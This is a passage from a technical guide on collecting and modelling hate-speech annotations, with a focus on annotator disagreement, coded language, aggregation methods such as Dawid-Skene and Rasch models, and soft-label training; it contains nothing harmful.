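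Most of these gaps were modest. The researchers measured intensity as the number of harsher labels minus the number of milder ones, divided by the total number of disagreements. The result was usually between -0.25 and 0.25. At 0.25, one side gives the harsher label in five of every eight disagreements. Transgender annotators were an exception, differing from others both strongly and often. But the researchers accepted results with up to a 10% chance of arising by accident, a looser standard than usual.

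Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, used the same dataset to examine which wording leads people to rate a comment as hateful. They compared white annotators with everyone else, using 44,813 ratings of comments about people of colour. An annotator's race changed which wording predicted a high rating, but this explained only 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the wording itself and the average difference between the groups. White annotators reacted more to explicit words of attack, and annotators of colour reacted more to material that depends on context. This pattern would be important for dog whistles if it held up, but the groups of words changed when the researchers represented the text with a different language model, so it is still a hypothesis worth testing on coded posts.

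### Experts and crowd-workers

Developers can also use expert annotators, but datasets differ in whom they count as experts. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), the experts behind hate speech datasets are sometimes the researchers themselves and sometimes staff of organisations that work against hatred. The creators of one dataset did not say who their experts were.

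In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), six German-speaking crowd-workers labelled comments from political parties' TikTok accounts as hostile to immigrants or not. A specialist then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' answers. The specialist agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the workers had been unanimous. The specialist also agreed more closely with individual workers (an average kappa of 0.65) than the workers did with each other (0.47).

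Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the majority vote is reliable enough to test models against. That is reasonable for the collection as a whole, but on the comments the workers disagreed on, the specialist must have agreed with the majority less than 88.3% of the time. With only one specialist, we also can't tell whether another would have sided with the majority on those comments.

The workers agreed more on whether a comment was about immigrants (an alpha of 0.57 to 0.59) than on whether it was hostile (0.43 to 0.49). When a comment contains a dog whistle, however, it can be harder to tell whom it is about than whether it is hostile, because the coded word hides the target. If three crowd-workers all miss the code, their votes will be unanimous, and a developer who sends an expert only the posts with split votes won't send that one.

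Activists are another kind of expert. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Waseem in which amateurs were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to label posts as racist or sexist. They call the amateurs' extra labels mistakes, which assumes that the activists were right. But they also cite a study in which a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged tweets in language associated with black Americans as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in language associated with white Americans.

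Experts also disagree with one another. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports an average disagreement score of 0.30 between expert annotators on posts that name a social group, compared with 0.13 on other posts. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three people trained in law or criminology judged whether tweets were hate speech that a court could punish. For one tweet, only the third expert said yes, after considering its timing, the political climate and an implied reference to the wall on the US–Mexico border. Under the study's scoring scheme, one vote out of three makes a tweet "unlikely" to be prosecutable. An annotator who recognises a coded reference can be outnumbered in the same way.

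### Baseline, shift and residual

To compare the influence of group membership with that of individual differences, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, split each label into three parts:

y = c(x) + δ(x, z) + ε

Here y is one annotator's label for post x, with 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive". The baseline, c(x), is the share of a broad pool of annotators who would call the post offensive. The demographic shift, δ(x, z), is how far people with the annotator's profile z depart from that baseline on this post. The residual, ε, is what is left, which averages zero among people with the same profile.

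In an invented example, 40% of the annotator pool would call a post offensive, but 50% of the women over 60 would. The baseline is 0.4 and the demographic shift for these women is 0.1. Margaret, 67, labels the post offensive (1), so her residual is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Joan, 70, labels it not offensive (0), so her residual is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. For both women, the residual is five times as large in magnitude as the demographic shift.

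Now suppose a developer asks n women with this profile and averages their labels. Call the variance of one residual σ², and suppose the women answer independently:

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of n residuals has variance nσ².
2. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². The average residual therefore has variance nσ² ÷ n², which is σ²/n.
3. All the women share the same shift, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

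In this case σ² is 0.25. For one woman, the typical size of the residual is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5, which is five times as large as a shift of 0.1. For 100 women it is the square root of 0.0025, or 0.05, which is small enough for the shift to be visible.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation among labels for the same post in any of three datasets, and in two of them none explained more than 2.6%. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two annotators from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

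Demographic information was still useful for estimating averages. Telling language models about each annotator's background hardly improved their predictions of that person's label, but it did improve their predictions of the share of a group, or of all annotators, who would call a post offensive. For all annotators together, the average squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128 when models without extra training also reasoned about how an annotator's background might affect their reading of the post.

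Part of this improvement came from the models predicting less agreement among annotators, so a developer shouldn't attribute all of it to knowledge about particular groups. For 37% of the posts, the models without profiles predicted that fewer than one annotator in ten would object. With profiles and reasoning, that share fell to about 26%, and the true figure was 17%.

Averaging over more annotators also doesn't correct for a pool's ignorance of coded speech. Suppose 20% of a pool know a code, half of those call a post hateful, and nobody else does. The baseline is then 10%. A thousand annotators will estimate that 10% much more precisely than ten would, but the estimate won't get any closer to the 50% found among people who understand the post.

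### Cultural values

An annotator's country may matter, in addition to age, gender and ethnicity. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for datasets of safety ratings that recorded annotators' demographics and some information about country. They found eight among 1,062 candidates, covering offensive posts, chatbot conversations and generated images.

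They placed each rater in a cultural zone using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. In six of the eight datasets, a statistical model that already included demographics explained the ratings better when cultural zone was added.

The effect was again small. Accounting for cultural zone reduced the unexplained variation in raters' strictness by about 5% on average. The reduction ranged from zero to 18.5% and was largest for a dataset about stereotypes in images. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 6.2% in the study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, because they cover only differences in raters' general strictness, not all the disagreement over a given post.

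Small average effects can still change the label on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. About 10% of items in most of the datasets qualified. One was an angry comment about the Catholic Church. All five raters from countries with traditional, self-expressive values objected to it, but none of the eight from countries with secular, self-expressive values did. Another praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality. Eleven of the 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it harmful, compared with one of the five from secular countries that emphasise survival.

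The researchers describe such items as unsafe content that a less varied pool of raters would miss. That assumes the objecting quadrant is always right, and few people would accept its judgement on both of these posts. The 10% also depends on the threshold, and fell to about 3% under a stricter one. Under the study's method, an item can count towards the 10% if two of three raters in one quadrant object and eight raters in another see no harm. Saakyan and colleagues also acknowledge that country is a crude stand-in for a person's culture.

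### Disagreement inside a targeted group

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether members of a targeted group read posts alike. If they do, a developer could recruit a few of them and rely on their judgments. The study used three reclaimed slurs, one each for gay people, black people and women, and annotators from the corresponding community judged 100 posts per slur. For each post they said whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech. They answered the last question twice, first supposing that the writer belonged to the group and then that the writer did not.

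| Slur against | Overall alpha | Alpha on whether the use was derogatory |
|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Black people | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Women | 0.21 | 0.33 |

All of these are far below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The interviews suggest some reasons. One trans participant did not use the slur for gay people because it seemed to belong to gay men who are not trans. Another participant had grown up in Nigeria, where other slurs were more common. A tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" made one person think of Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

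Only 21 people completed the task, six to nine for each slur. They were volunteers recruited through networks for black people, queer people and women who work in AI, and more than 60% of those who signed up dropped out. Some spoke English as a second language, and nobody received training. Several posts were not about people, because the slur for gay men also means a cigarette in Britain and the slur for women also means a female dog.

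Chance and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is not representative. No outsiders labelled the same posts, so the study can't show whether members of a group agree with each other more than outsiders would. But it clearly shows that belonging to the same group doesn't guarantee agreement. A developer who had asked one person from each community would have collected 300 confident labels, many of which another member of the same community would have rejected.

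### From group averages to individuals

The ecological fallacy is inferring what a person thinks from the average of their group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, give the example that white annotators may be more likely on average to call African American English toxic, though many white annotators do not.

Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would call a post hateful. That is a large difference by the standards of these studies, but if a developer picks one person at random from each group, the two will give the same label 48% of the time. In 36% of cases only the person from A will choose "hateful", and in 16% only the person from B will. Someone who guessed each person's label from their group would be wrong 40% of the time.

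Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group membership helps predict how individual annotators label toxicity. They trained a model on 111,780 labels from 5,002 Americans, with a separate component for each annotator. Adding components for gender, age, education or sexual orientation didn't significantly improve its predictions, and randomly assigned groups did about as well as real ones. The model was already trained on each person's earlier labels, so groups may still matter when a developer knows nothing else about an annotator. The result suggests that an annotator's earlier labels predict her judgments better than her demographic profile does. The researchers mention attitudes and moral values among the other things that might shape how people label.

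For coded speech, the developer also has to separate identity and belief from knowledge. Mendelsohn and colleagues note that researchers outside a dog whistle's in-group may not know that it exists. Members of the targeted group may not know it either, since its users intend it for someone else. In an invented case, four people label Frank's post about the "cosmopolitan elite":

| Annotator | Identity | Knows the antisemitic sense? | View of the post | Label |
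|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leah | Jewish | No | Sees a complaint about the rich | Not hateful |
| Naomi | Jewish | Yes | Dislikes it, but reserves "hateful" for open abuse | Not hateful |
| Dan | Not Jewish | Yes, from monitoring extremist forums | Sees an attack on Jews | Hateful |
| Carl | Not Jewish | Yes, from posting on those forums | Sees an attack on Jews and approves | Not hateful |

A developer who recorded only identity would conclude that Jewish readers don't mind the post and that other readers are divided. But the three "not hateful" labels have different causes. Carl understands the post as well as Dan does, so the developer can rely on him to explain what it means, but not to judge whether it is acceptable.

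### Whom to recruit, how many and what to ask

Who should label the posts depends on what the label records. If it records how readers feel, the annotators should resemble those readers, including in their politics, because political leaning made more difference than race in the first study by Sap and colleagues. If annotators have to apply a written rule, they need to understand the rule and the language of the posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) recruited 36 annotators, three for each combination of language and country, after screening candidates for fluency, experience and familiarity with local usage.

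For posts that may contain dog whistles, a developer should include annotators who have shown that they know the codes, from both inside and outside the targeted group. Several members of the group are better than one, given how much the annotators of reclaimed slurs disagreed. Without these annotators, the developer may not learn that a post has a coded reading, whether or not that reading should decide the label.

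The number of annotators depends on how precise the answer has to be. If 40% of a large pool would call a post hateful, the σ²/n rule gives the typical error in the share that a smaller random sample would report:

| Annotators per post | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 28 percentage points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 25 | 10 points |
| 100 | 5 points |

Datasets in this field commonly have three annotators per post, and 14 of the 135 that Wang and colleagues surveyed had only one for at least some posts. That is too few to measure how a group reads a particular post. To detect a 10-point difference between two groups with reasonable confidence, a developer would need about 200 people from each. At the 8.3 cents per label that Hakimi and colleagues paid, labeling one post would cost about $33.

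Few developers can afford this for every post, but they can collect a few labels on most posts and many on those that split annotators or may contain a code. A developer who only wants to know whether one group is generally stricter can spread its members over many posts and average their labels, but she would miss shifts that occur only on some posts. In an example from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, Japanese annotators were less likely than others to find posts offensive overall, but a model correctly predicted that they would object to a post on a historically sensitive subject.

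Simulated annotators do not yet solve the problem of cost. Giorgi and colleagues gave a small language model the profile of each human annotator, but the direction and strength of its biases barely correlated with those of the people it imitated. Saakyan and colleagues tested newer small models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. On the one dataset with ratings from all four cultural quadrants, these models did not consistently beat a program that always answered "unsafe". Larger models may do better, but a developer would need ratings from real annotators to check.

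Sap and colleagues recommend that dataset creators report annotators' attitudes as well as their demographics. Their second study used a single question for each attitude, so collecting this information need not take long. Saakyan and colleagues advise asking for country of birth or longest residence, because an annotator may have moved to their present country only recently. Such answers are sensitive, particularly alongside labels on political posts. Goyal and colleagues had an outside company hold the raters' personal details and pass on only the labels, under pseudonyms.

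The developer should also test what annotators know instead of relying on their own estimates. After an annotator has labelled a post, the developer can show the expression alone and ask what meanings it can have. Asking beforehand would alert the annotator to the coded meaning. Tom's answer would show that he had never come across the hostile meaning, so the developer could distinguish his "not hateful" label from Ruth's.

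## Collecting labels so that disagreement can be told from error

Asking what an expression can mean separates Tom's "not hateful" label from Ruth's. But the same label can also come from a slip, missing context, or a narrow definition of "hateful". To tell these causes apart, a developer has to ask several questions about each post, in an order that doesn't give away the answers.

### Asking one thing at a time

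For Frank's post, the procedure could run like this:

1. Show the post alone and ask whether it is hateful. The choices are "hateful", "not hateful" and "unclear". Ask for a one-sentence reason, and ask anyone who chooses "unclear" what is missing.
2. Ask what the writer means by "cosmopolitan elite" in this post.
3. Show the phrase by itself and ask what else it can mean.
4. Explain the coded meaning and how common the innocent use is, then repeat the first question.
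5. Show the thread and some of the writer's other posts, then repeat it again.
6. At least two weeks later, show some of the posts again with the explanation and the thread, and ask once more.

Annotators should finish step 1 for a whole batch before they see any later step, because once one code has been explained to them, they will be suspicious of the next post. Steps 2 and 3 should also cover ordinary phrases in harmless posts, or annotators will learn that any phrase the developer picks out is a code.

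The answers help to separate the four sources of disagreement. The last column counts the ten annotators of the original cosmopolitan example.

| What the answers show | Likely cause | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only the ordinary meaning in steps 2 and 3 | Did not know the code | 2 |
| Chooses "unclear" at first and decides in step 5 | Lacked context | 2 |
| Knows the code and keeps to one label throughout | Places the line differently | 5 |
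| Gives a reason that contradicts the label, or changes the label when nothing new has appeared | Slipped | 1 |

Splitting the question can also raise agreement. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) describes a pilot with 24 people. One group labelled comments as hate speech or not, using the definition in Malta's criminal code. The other answered smaller questions, such as whether a comment was negative, whether it targeted a minority, and whether it contained a suggestion or a threat, and the researchers derived the hate speech label from those answers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.54 for the first group and 0.69 for the second. Part of the gain probably comes from the researchers applying one rule to everyone's answers instead of leaving the final decision to each annotator. Smaller questions would be worth asking even without the gain, because they help tell error from disagreement. An annotator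 who misses the code in Frank's post will answer that it targets no minority, while one who reserves "hateful" for open abuse will answer that it does.

Much of the evidence on reasons and "unclear" answers comes from another task, natural language inference, in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When annotators could choose several labels, they chose only one 83% of the time, according to *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023). That suggests most people won't use an "unclear" option to avoid deciding. Asking for reasons can also uncover disagreement that doesn't show in the labels. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of the data, people gave the same label but read the text differently, as Leah and Naomi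 did when they both called Frank's post "not hateful".

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used annotators' reasons to decide which labels were errors. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error only if everyone who had given it rejected all their own reasons for it. They found such errors in 188 of the 500 pairs. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 for the original labels and 0.50 after the researchers removed each label that its own annotator had rejected. When they instead kept only the labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, it was 0.69.

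For coded speech, the first filter is much safer than the second. An annotator who rejects her own reason has probably made a mistake, but three colleagues who reject someone else's reason may not know the code. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also discarded 331 "I don't know" answers before the second round. A developer labelling dog whistles should keep such answers, because some will come from people who recognised a possible code but couldn't tell whether the writer meant it.

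### What context changes

*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) gives an example of a sentence about autism that is hard to judge on its own. The surrounding sentences show that the writer is alluding to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism.

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of context on a larger scale. For each of 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups, they had GPT-4o invent a harmful and a harmless version of the comments before and after it. Each item received six labels, half from members of the group it mentioned and half from other people. Adding context changed some labels from "harmless" to "toxic" for statements about Muslims, women and black people, but mostly changed labels from "toxic" to "harmless" for the other five groups.

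With context, disagreement between group members and outsiders fell for statements about Asian and black people but rose for the other six groups. Readers who see a thread may agree on what the writer meant and still disagree about whether it was acceptable. The experiment shows that context can change labels, but it doesn't show how often real threads do, because GPT-4o wrote these threads to push readers in a particular direction.

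People also consider who is speaking when they judge whether a post is hateful. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), which drew on interviews with seven researchers who had experienced or studied online hate, lists the speaker's characteristics among eight things that shape such judgements. Annotators can use information about the writer to tell whether a slur is reclaimed, but it may also lead them to judge the person instead of the post. The developer should keep the labels from before and after step 5 to see how much that step changed them. The developer should also store what each annotator saw. Otherwise engineers may train a classifier on the text alone, using labels that depended on the thread.

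### How consistent annotators are with themselves

Some labels would change if the same person labeled the text again, even if the developer added nothing. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowd-workers label 50 texts for each of four tasks and then label them again two weeks later. When judging offensiveness, workers gave the same answer both times in 74.4% of cases, while two different workers agreed in 68.3%.

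Workers disagreed with their own earlier answers about 26% of the time and with a colleague's about 32% of the time. If all the workers had the same underlying views and only wavered from day to day, the two figures would be equal. So only the gap of about six points reflects lasting differences between people. The true gap may be smaller, because workers who remembered their first answers would have looked more consistent than they were.

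The sample was only 16 people, and the texts were unusually difficult because the researchers chose ones that had already divided annotators. Still, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation* attributes much of the variation to differences between people because individuals usually choose one clear label, and the result complicates that conclusion by showing that someone can choose one clear label and then the opposite one two weeks later.

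Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use repeated items to sort texts by type. If annotators disagree with each other but each gives the same label when they see the text again, the label should be a matter of opinion. If they also change their own labels, the text should be ambiguous or difficult. Two researchers then classified the texts by hand, but they agreed poorly on the offensive language (a kappa of 0.26), and the final categories did not match the consistency figures. So although repeated items are a good way to estimate how much noise a dataset contains, we can't yet use them to explain why people disagree about a particular post.

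A changed label isn't always a mistake. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), experts and non-experts identified techniques of social influence, and agreement with their own earlier labels averaged an alpha of only 0.514 for experts and 0.394 for non-experts. According to the study, perfect self-agreement would rule out any improvement in competence. An annotator who learns a code between two rounds ought to change her label, so step 6 repeats posts whose codes the annotators already know.

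Label quality can also decline over a long project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three native Setswana speakers who labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative or neutral in eight batches. Kappa fell by more than 32 points between batches, and two annotators began giving long runs of the same label, as if they had stopped paying attention. Kappa was 0.98 when annotators labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other, compared with 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. The first figure is so high that the annotators may have been conferring. Recording the time of every label lets a developer check for both problems.

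### Letting annotators compare cases

*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) recruited people who knew Myanmar's politics but were not necessarily experts on hate speech. The researchers gave both members of each annotator pair the same posts, 100 a day for four days. Average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93%.

The rise in raw agreement looks like learning, but it would also occur if later batches contained fewer hateful posts. The study notes that two annotators can agree on 99% of posts and still have a kappa of 0.

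When annotators discuss a post, those who recognise a coded term can explain it to those who don't. If Leah changes her label after Dan tells her the history of "cosmopolitan", the discussion has filled a gap in her knowledge. If Naomi, who already knew the history, changes hers because the others outnumber her, the dataset loses a considered judgement. Circulating reasons without names, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, spreads the knowledge with less social pressure. The developer should keep each person's first and final labels, with a reason for any change.

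### Predicting how another group would label a post

Developers who can't recruit enough members of a group sometimes ask other people to predict its reaction. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, collected such predictions for 2,310 YouTube comments on American news videos. Democrats, Republicans and independents said whether each comment offended them and whether it would offend the other two groups.

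Republicans were the worst at predicting the other groups' reactions, and their own reactions were the hardest for Democrats and independents to predict. Democrats and independents agreed most when predicting what would offend Republicans, yet they were often wrong. A developer who saw only those predictions would have taken the agreement as a sign of reliable data, when it came from a shared stereotype.

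In *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate what percentage of women, or of men, would call a comment toxic, which is a better question than asking for one verdict for a whole group. They compared the predictions for 120 comments with the labels of at least 50 women and 50 men per comment. The predictions varied less than individual labels but were biased, tending to be too low for toxic comments and too high for harmless ones.

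If every label costs the same, asking the group directly is better than collecting predictions of its labels. Predictions were more accurate only when a label from the group cost ten times as much as a prediction and the developer could afford no more than one such label per comment. With a limited budget, the best method was to collect many predictions and correct them with one to three direct labels.

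Language models can make these predictions too. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that one model's estimate of women's reactions was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. Accuracy fell for smaller and more specific groups, and most models were worse than people at predicting where men and non-binary people would differ. People who know a particular code are also a small and specific group, so a developer should test how well a model predicts their reactions before relying on it.

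Asking annotators to predict how others will label a post may be more useful as a check on what the annotators themselves understood. If Naomi and Leah both label Frank's post "not hateful", but Naomi expects 60% of Jewish readers to disagree and Leah expects 5%, Naomi has probably seen the coded meaning and Leah probably hasn't.

### How many labels a post needs

Suppose 40% of all readers would call a post hateful. Three annotators chosen at random can produce a "hateful" majority in two ways:

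- Exactly two choose "hateful", with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288.
- All three do, with probability 0.4³ = 0.064.

The total is 0.352, so the panel returns the minority view 35% of the time. The same calculation for other panels gives:

| Share of readers who would say "hateful" | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 25 annotators | 101 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
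| 20% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

Labeling each post with five annotators instead of three costs two-thirds more and barely helps when readers dispute the post. Three annotators are usually enough for a post that only 10% of readers object to.

A developer can save money by asking three annotators first and adding more only if they disagree. But this would miss more than a quarter of posts like the 40% post, because all three annotators will choose "not hateful" 22% of the time and "hateful" 6% of the time. The developer should also add annotators whenever someone chooses "unclear" or mentions a coded meaning, and for a random sample of the unanimous posts.

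None of this makes up for a pool of annotators who don't know the code.

### Dawid and Skene's error rates

Instead of counting votes equally, a developer can estimate how reliable each annotator is. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes one true label per post, gives each annotator a fixed chance of missing a hateful post and a fixed chance of flagging a harmless one. A common way to estimate these runs as follows:

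1. Take the majority label as a first guess at the truth.
2. Count how often each annotator departs from that guess, separately for "hateful" and "not hateful" posts.
3. Estimate each post's label again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Weighting labels by each annotator's accuracy can let a few accurate annotators outweigh a larger number of less accurate ones. Suppose two annotators who are right 95% of the time choose "hateful", and three who are right 60% of the time choose "not hateful". If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "hateful" are (0.95/0.05)² ÷ (0.6/0.4)³, or about 107 to 1.

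The result is different when the majority is careful but doesn't know a code. Suppose Dan and four such annotators label 100 posts. All five mark 20 openly hateful posts as hateful and 70 harmless ones as not hateful. The other ten posts are coded attacks, which only Dan marks as hateful. The majority vote labels 80 posts "not hateful", so Dan appears to have wrongly flagged ten of them, an error rate of 12.5%, while the others appear perfect. In the next round their votes get even more weight relative to his, and the estimates settle with all ten coded attacks labelled "not hateful".

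The four annotators missed the same ten posts for the same reason, but the method assumes that annotators' errors are independent. Under that assumption, four careful people would be very unlikely to miss the same ten posts, so the method wrongly treats ten mistakes by Dan as the more likely explanation.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) measured this kind of loss in a simulation with 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of 500 items received five labels. As the two groups truly disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view. The researchers' own model, which estimates a separate true label for each group, recovered most of both groups' labels while still discounting careless answers.

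Their simulation assumes that everyone in a group holds the same view, but annotators from the same group clearly disagreed about reclaimed slurs. The developer also has to choose the groups. For coded speech, it would be better to group annotators by their answers to step 3 of the collection procedure than by religion or race, since that would put Dan with Naomi, who knows the code, rather than with people who share his background. Each post would need several annotators who know the code, because the model was less accurate for the minority when few of its members had labelled an item.

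### Strictness and severity on one scale

Annotators can also differ in how readily they apply a label. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Dawid and Skene's method would count much of this difference as error. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, treats it as a difference in strictness and adjusts for it.

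In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) used the model to build the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for which 11,143 American crowd-workers labelled 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The workers answered ten questions about each comment, one on hate speech itself and the rest on topics such as respect, insult, dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

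The researchers needed some overlap to compare annotators who saw different comments. Each annotator received 20 comments that a few others also labelled, plus six from a shared reference set. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the same approach to language models acting as raters, reports that the reference set has 70 comments with more than 200 annotations each.

The model's equation is:

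log(P(k) ÷ P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ

P(k) is the probability that an annotator gives answer k to a question about a comment, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next answer down. θ is the comment's position on the scale from supportive to hateful. δ is the question's difficulty, which is higher for a question about genocide than for one about insult because fewer comments qualify. α is the annotator's threshold, and τ is the extra difficulty of reaching answer k from the one below. Kennedy and colleagues call α "severity", in the sense that an examiner who gives low marks is severe. An annotator who is strict about hate speech therefore has a low α, because they mark it readily.

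In this example, a single yes-or-no question has δ and τ both set to 0. Priya is strict (α = −1) and Mark is lenient (α = 1). For a post with θ = 1, Priya's log-odds of answering "hateful" are 1 − (−1) = 2, a probability of 88%.

| Annotator | Harsher post (θ = 1) | Milder post (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Priya (α = −1) | 88% | 50% |
| Mark (α = 1) | 50% | 12% |

If people like Mark labelled only the harsher post and people like Priya only the milder one, each post would get about 50% "hateful" votes. A soft label would treat the posts as equal, but the Rasch model would place them two points apart. This works even if Priya and Mark disagree, as long as each applies their own standards consistently, which Kennedy and colleagues consider more important than agreement between annotators.

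But α is the same for every post, and knowing a code affects how an annotator judges only some of them. Dan marked 30 of his 100 posts as hateful while the others marked 20, so his knowledge would appear in the model as strictness. And when the same annotators answer the same yes-or-no question about every post, a Rasch model's estimate of each post's severity depends only on how many annotators said "hateful", not on which ones. A coded attack that only Dan recognised would get the same severity estimate as a mild joke that only the most easily offended annotator marked as hateful.

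Kennedy and colleagues also removed annotators whose answers seemed poor, partly by checking how well the answers fitted the model. A developer who does this with coded speech could remove Dan because his pattern of answers is unusual, so they should first check what he knew. Fitting either model to the labels from step 5 is safer, because by then all the annotators have read the same explanation and seen the same thread. Any remaining differences are more likely to come from carelessness, which Dawid and Skene's method can estimate, or from strictness, which the Rasch model can estimate.

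## Training a model without collapsing the labels

A developer who has ten labels for the cosmopolitan post, four "hateful" and six "not hateful", can reduce them to one by majority vote before training. She can instead train the model on the vote share, on each annotator's labels, or on the labels of groups of annotators, all of which keep information that a majority vote discards. In recent experiments, these alternatives have usually brought models' scores closer to the annotators' votes but have seldom made the models better at deciding which posts to flag.

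### What each method keeps

A training method needs an input, a loss and an output. The loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the training label. Engineers train the model by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the average loss.

| Method | Input | Label in the loss | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | Text | The majority's label | One score |
| Soft labels | Text | The share of annotators who chose each label | One score |
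| Per-annotator heads | Text | Each annotator's own label | One score per annotator |
| Annotator embeddings | Text and the annotator's identity | That annotator's label | A score for the chosen annotator |
| Clusters | Text | The majority label within each cluster | One score per cluster |
| Demographic inputs | Text and the annotator's profile | That annotator's label | A score for the chosen profile |

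Soft labels preserve only how many annotators disagreed. Annotator-specific heads and embeddings also preserve which annotators disagreed. Clusters and demographic inputs preserve what kind of annotator gave each label, but not which individual.

### Soft labels

Most classifiers use a loss called cross-entropy. With two classes it is:

loss = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Let q be the share of "not hateful" in the training label, and p the probability that the model assigns to "not hateful". A majority vote sets q to 1 for the cosmopolitan post, so the loss is −ln(p). A prediction of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05, and a prediction of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.51. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty that the post is not hateful, even though four of the ten annotators called it hateful.

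A soft label sets q to 0.6, which reverses the order:

- Predicting 0.95 costs 0.6 × 0.051 + 0.4 × 2.996, or about 1.23.
- Predicting 0.60 costs 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916, or about 0.67.

Both predictions are above 0.5, so both give the hard label "not hateful". But training on the soft label increases the loss for overconfident predictions. The slope of the loss is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when the model's prediction p equals the vote share q, so the loss is lowest there.

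Some engineers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the lowest loss possible for that label, here 0.67. The losses for the two predictions are then 0.56 and 0. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on the model, so both losses train it in the same way. Copying the post once per label, the simplest form of strong perspectivism, has nearly the same effect. When the model predicts 0.95, the ten copies have an average loss of 1.23, the same as the cross-entropy with the soft label. If the model is given only the text, copying preserves no more information than a soft label does.

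The largest published gains from soft labels were measured against models that had barely learned the task. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) trained two language models on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. They reported macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. RoBERTa-Large's score rose from 48.6 with majority labels to 72.3 with soft labels. But a model that called every post "not hateful" would score about 47.8, and the other model, BERT-Large, scored 47.8 with majority labels. On a set of conversations with chatbots, soft labels raised one model's score from 45.1 to 57.7 and lowered the other's from 61.2 to 49.0.

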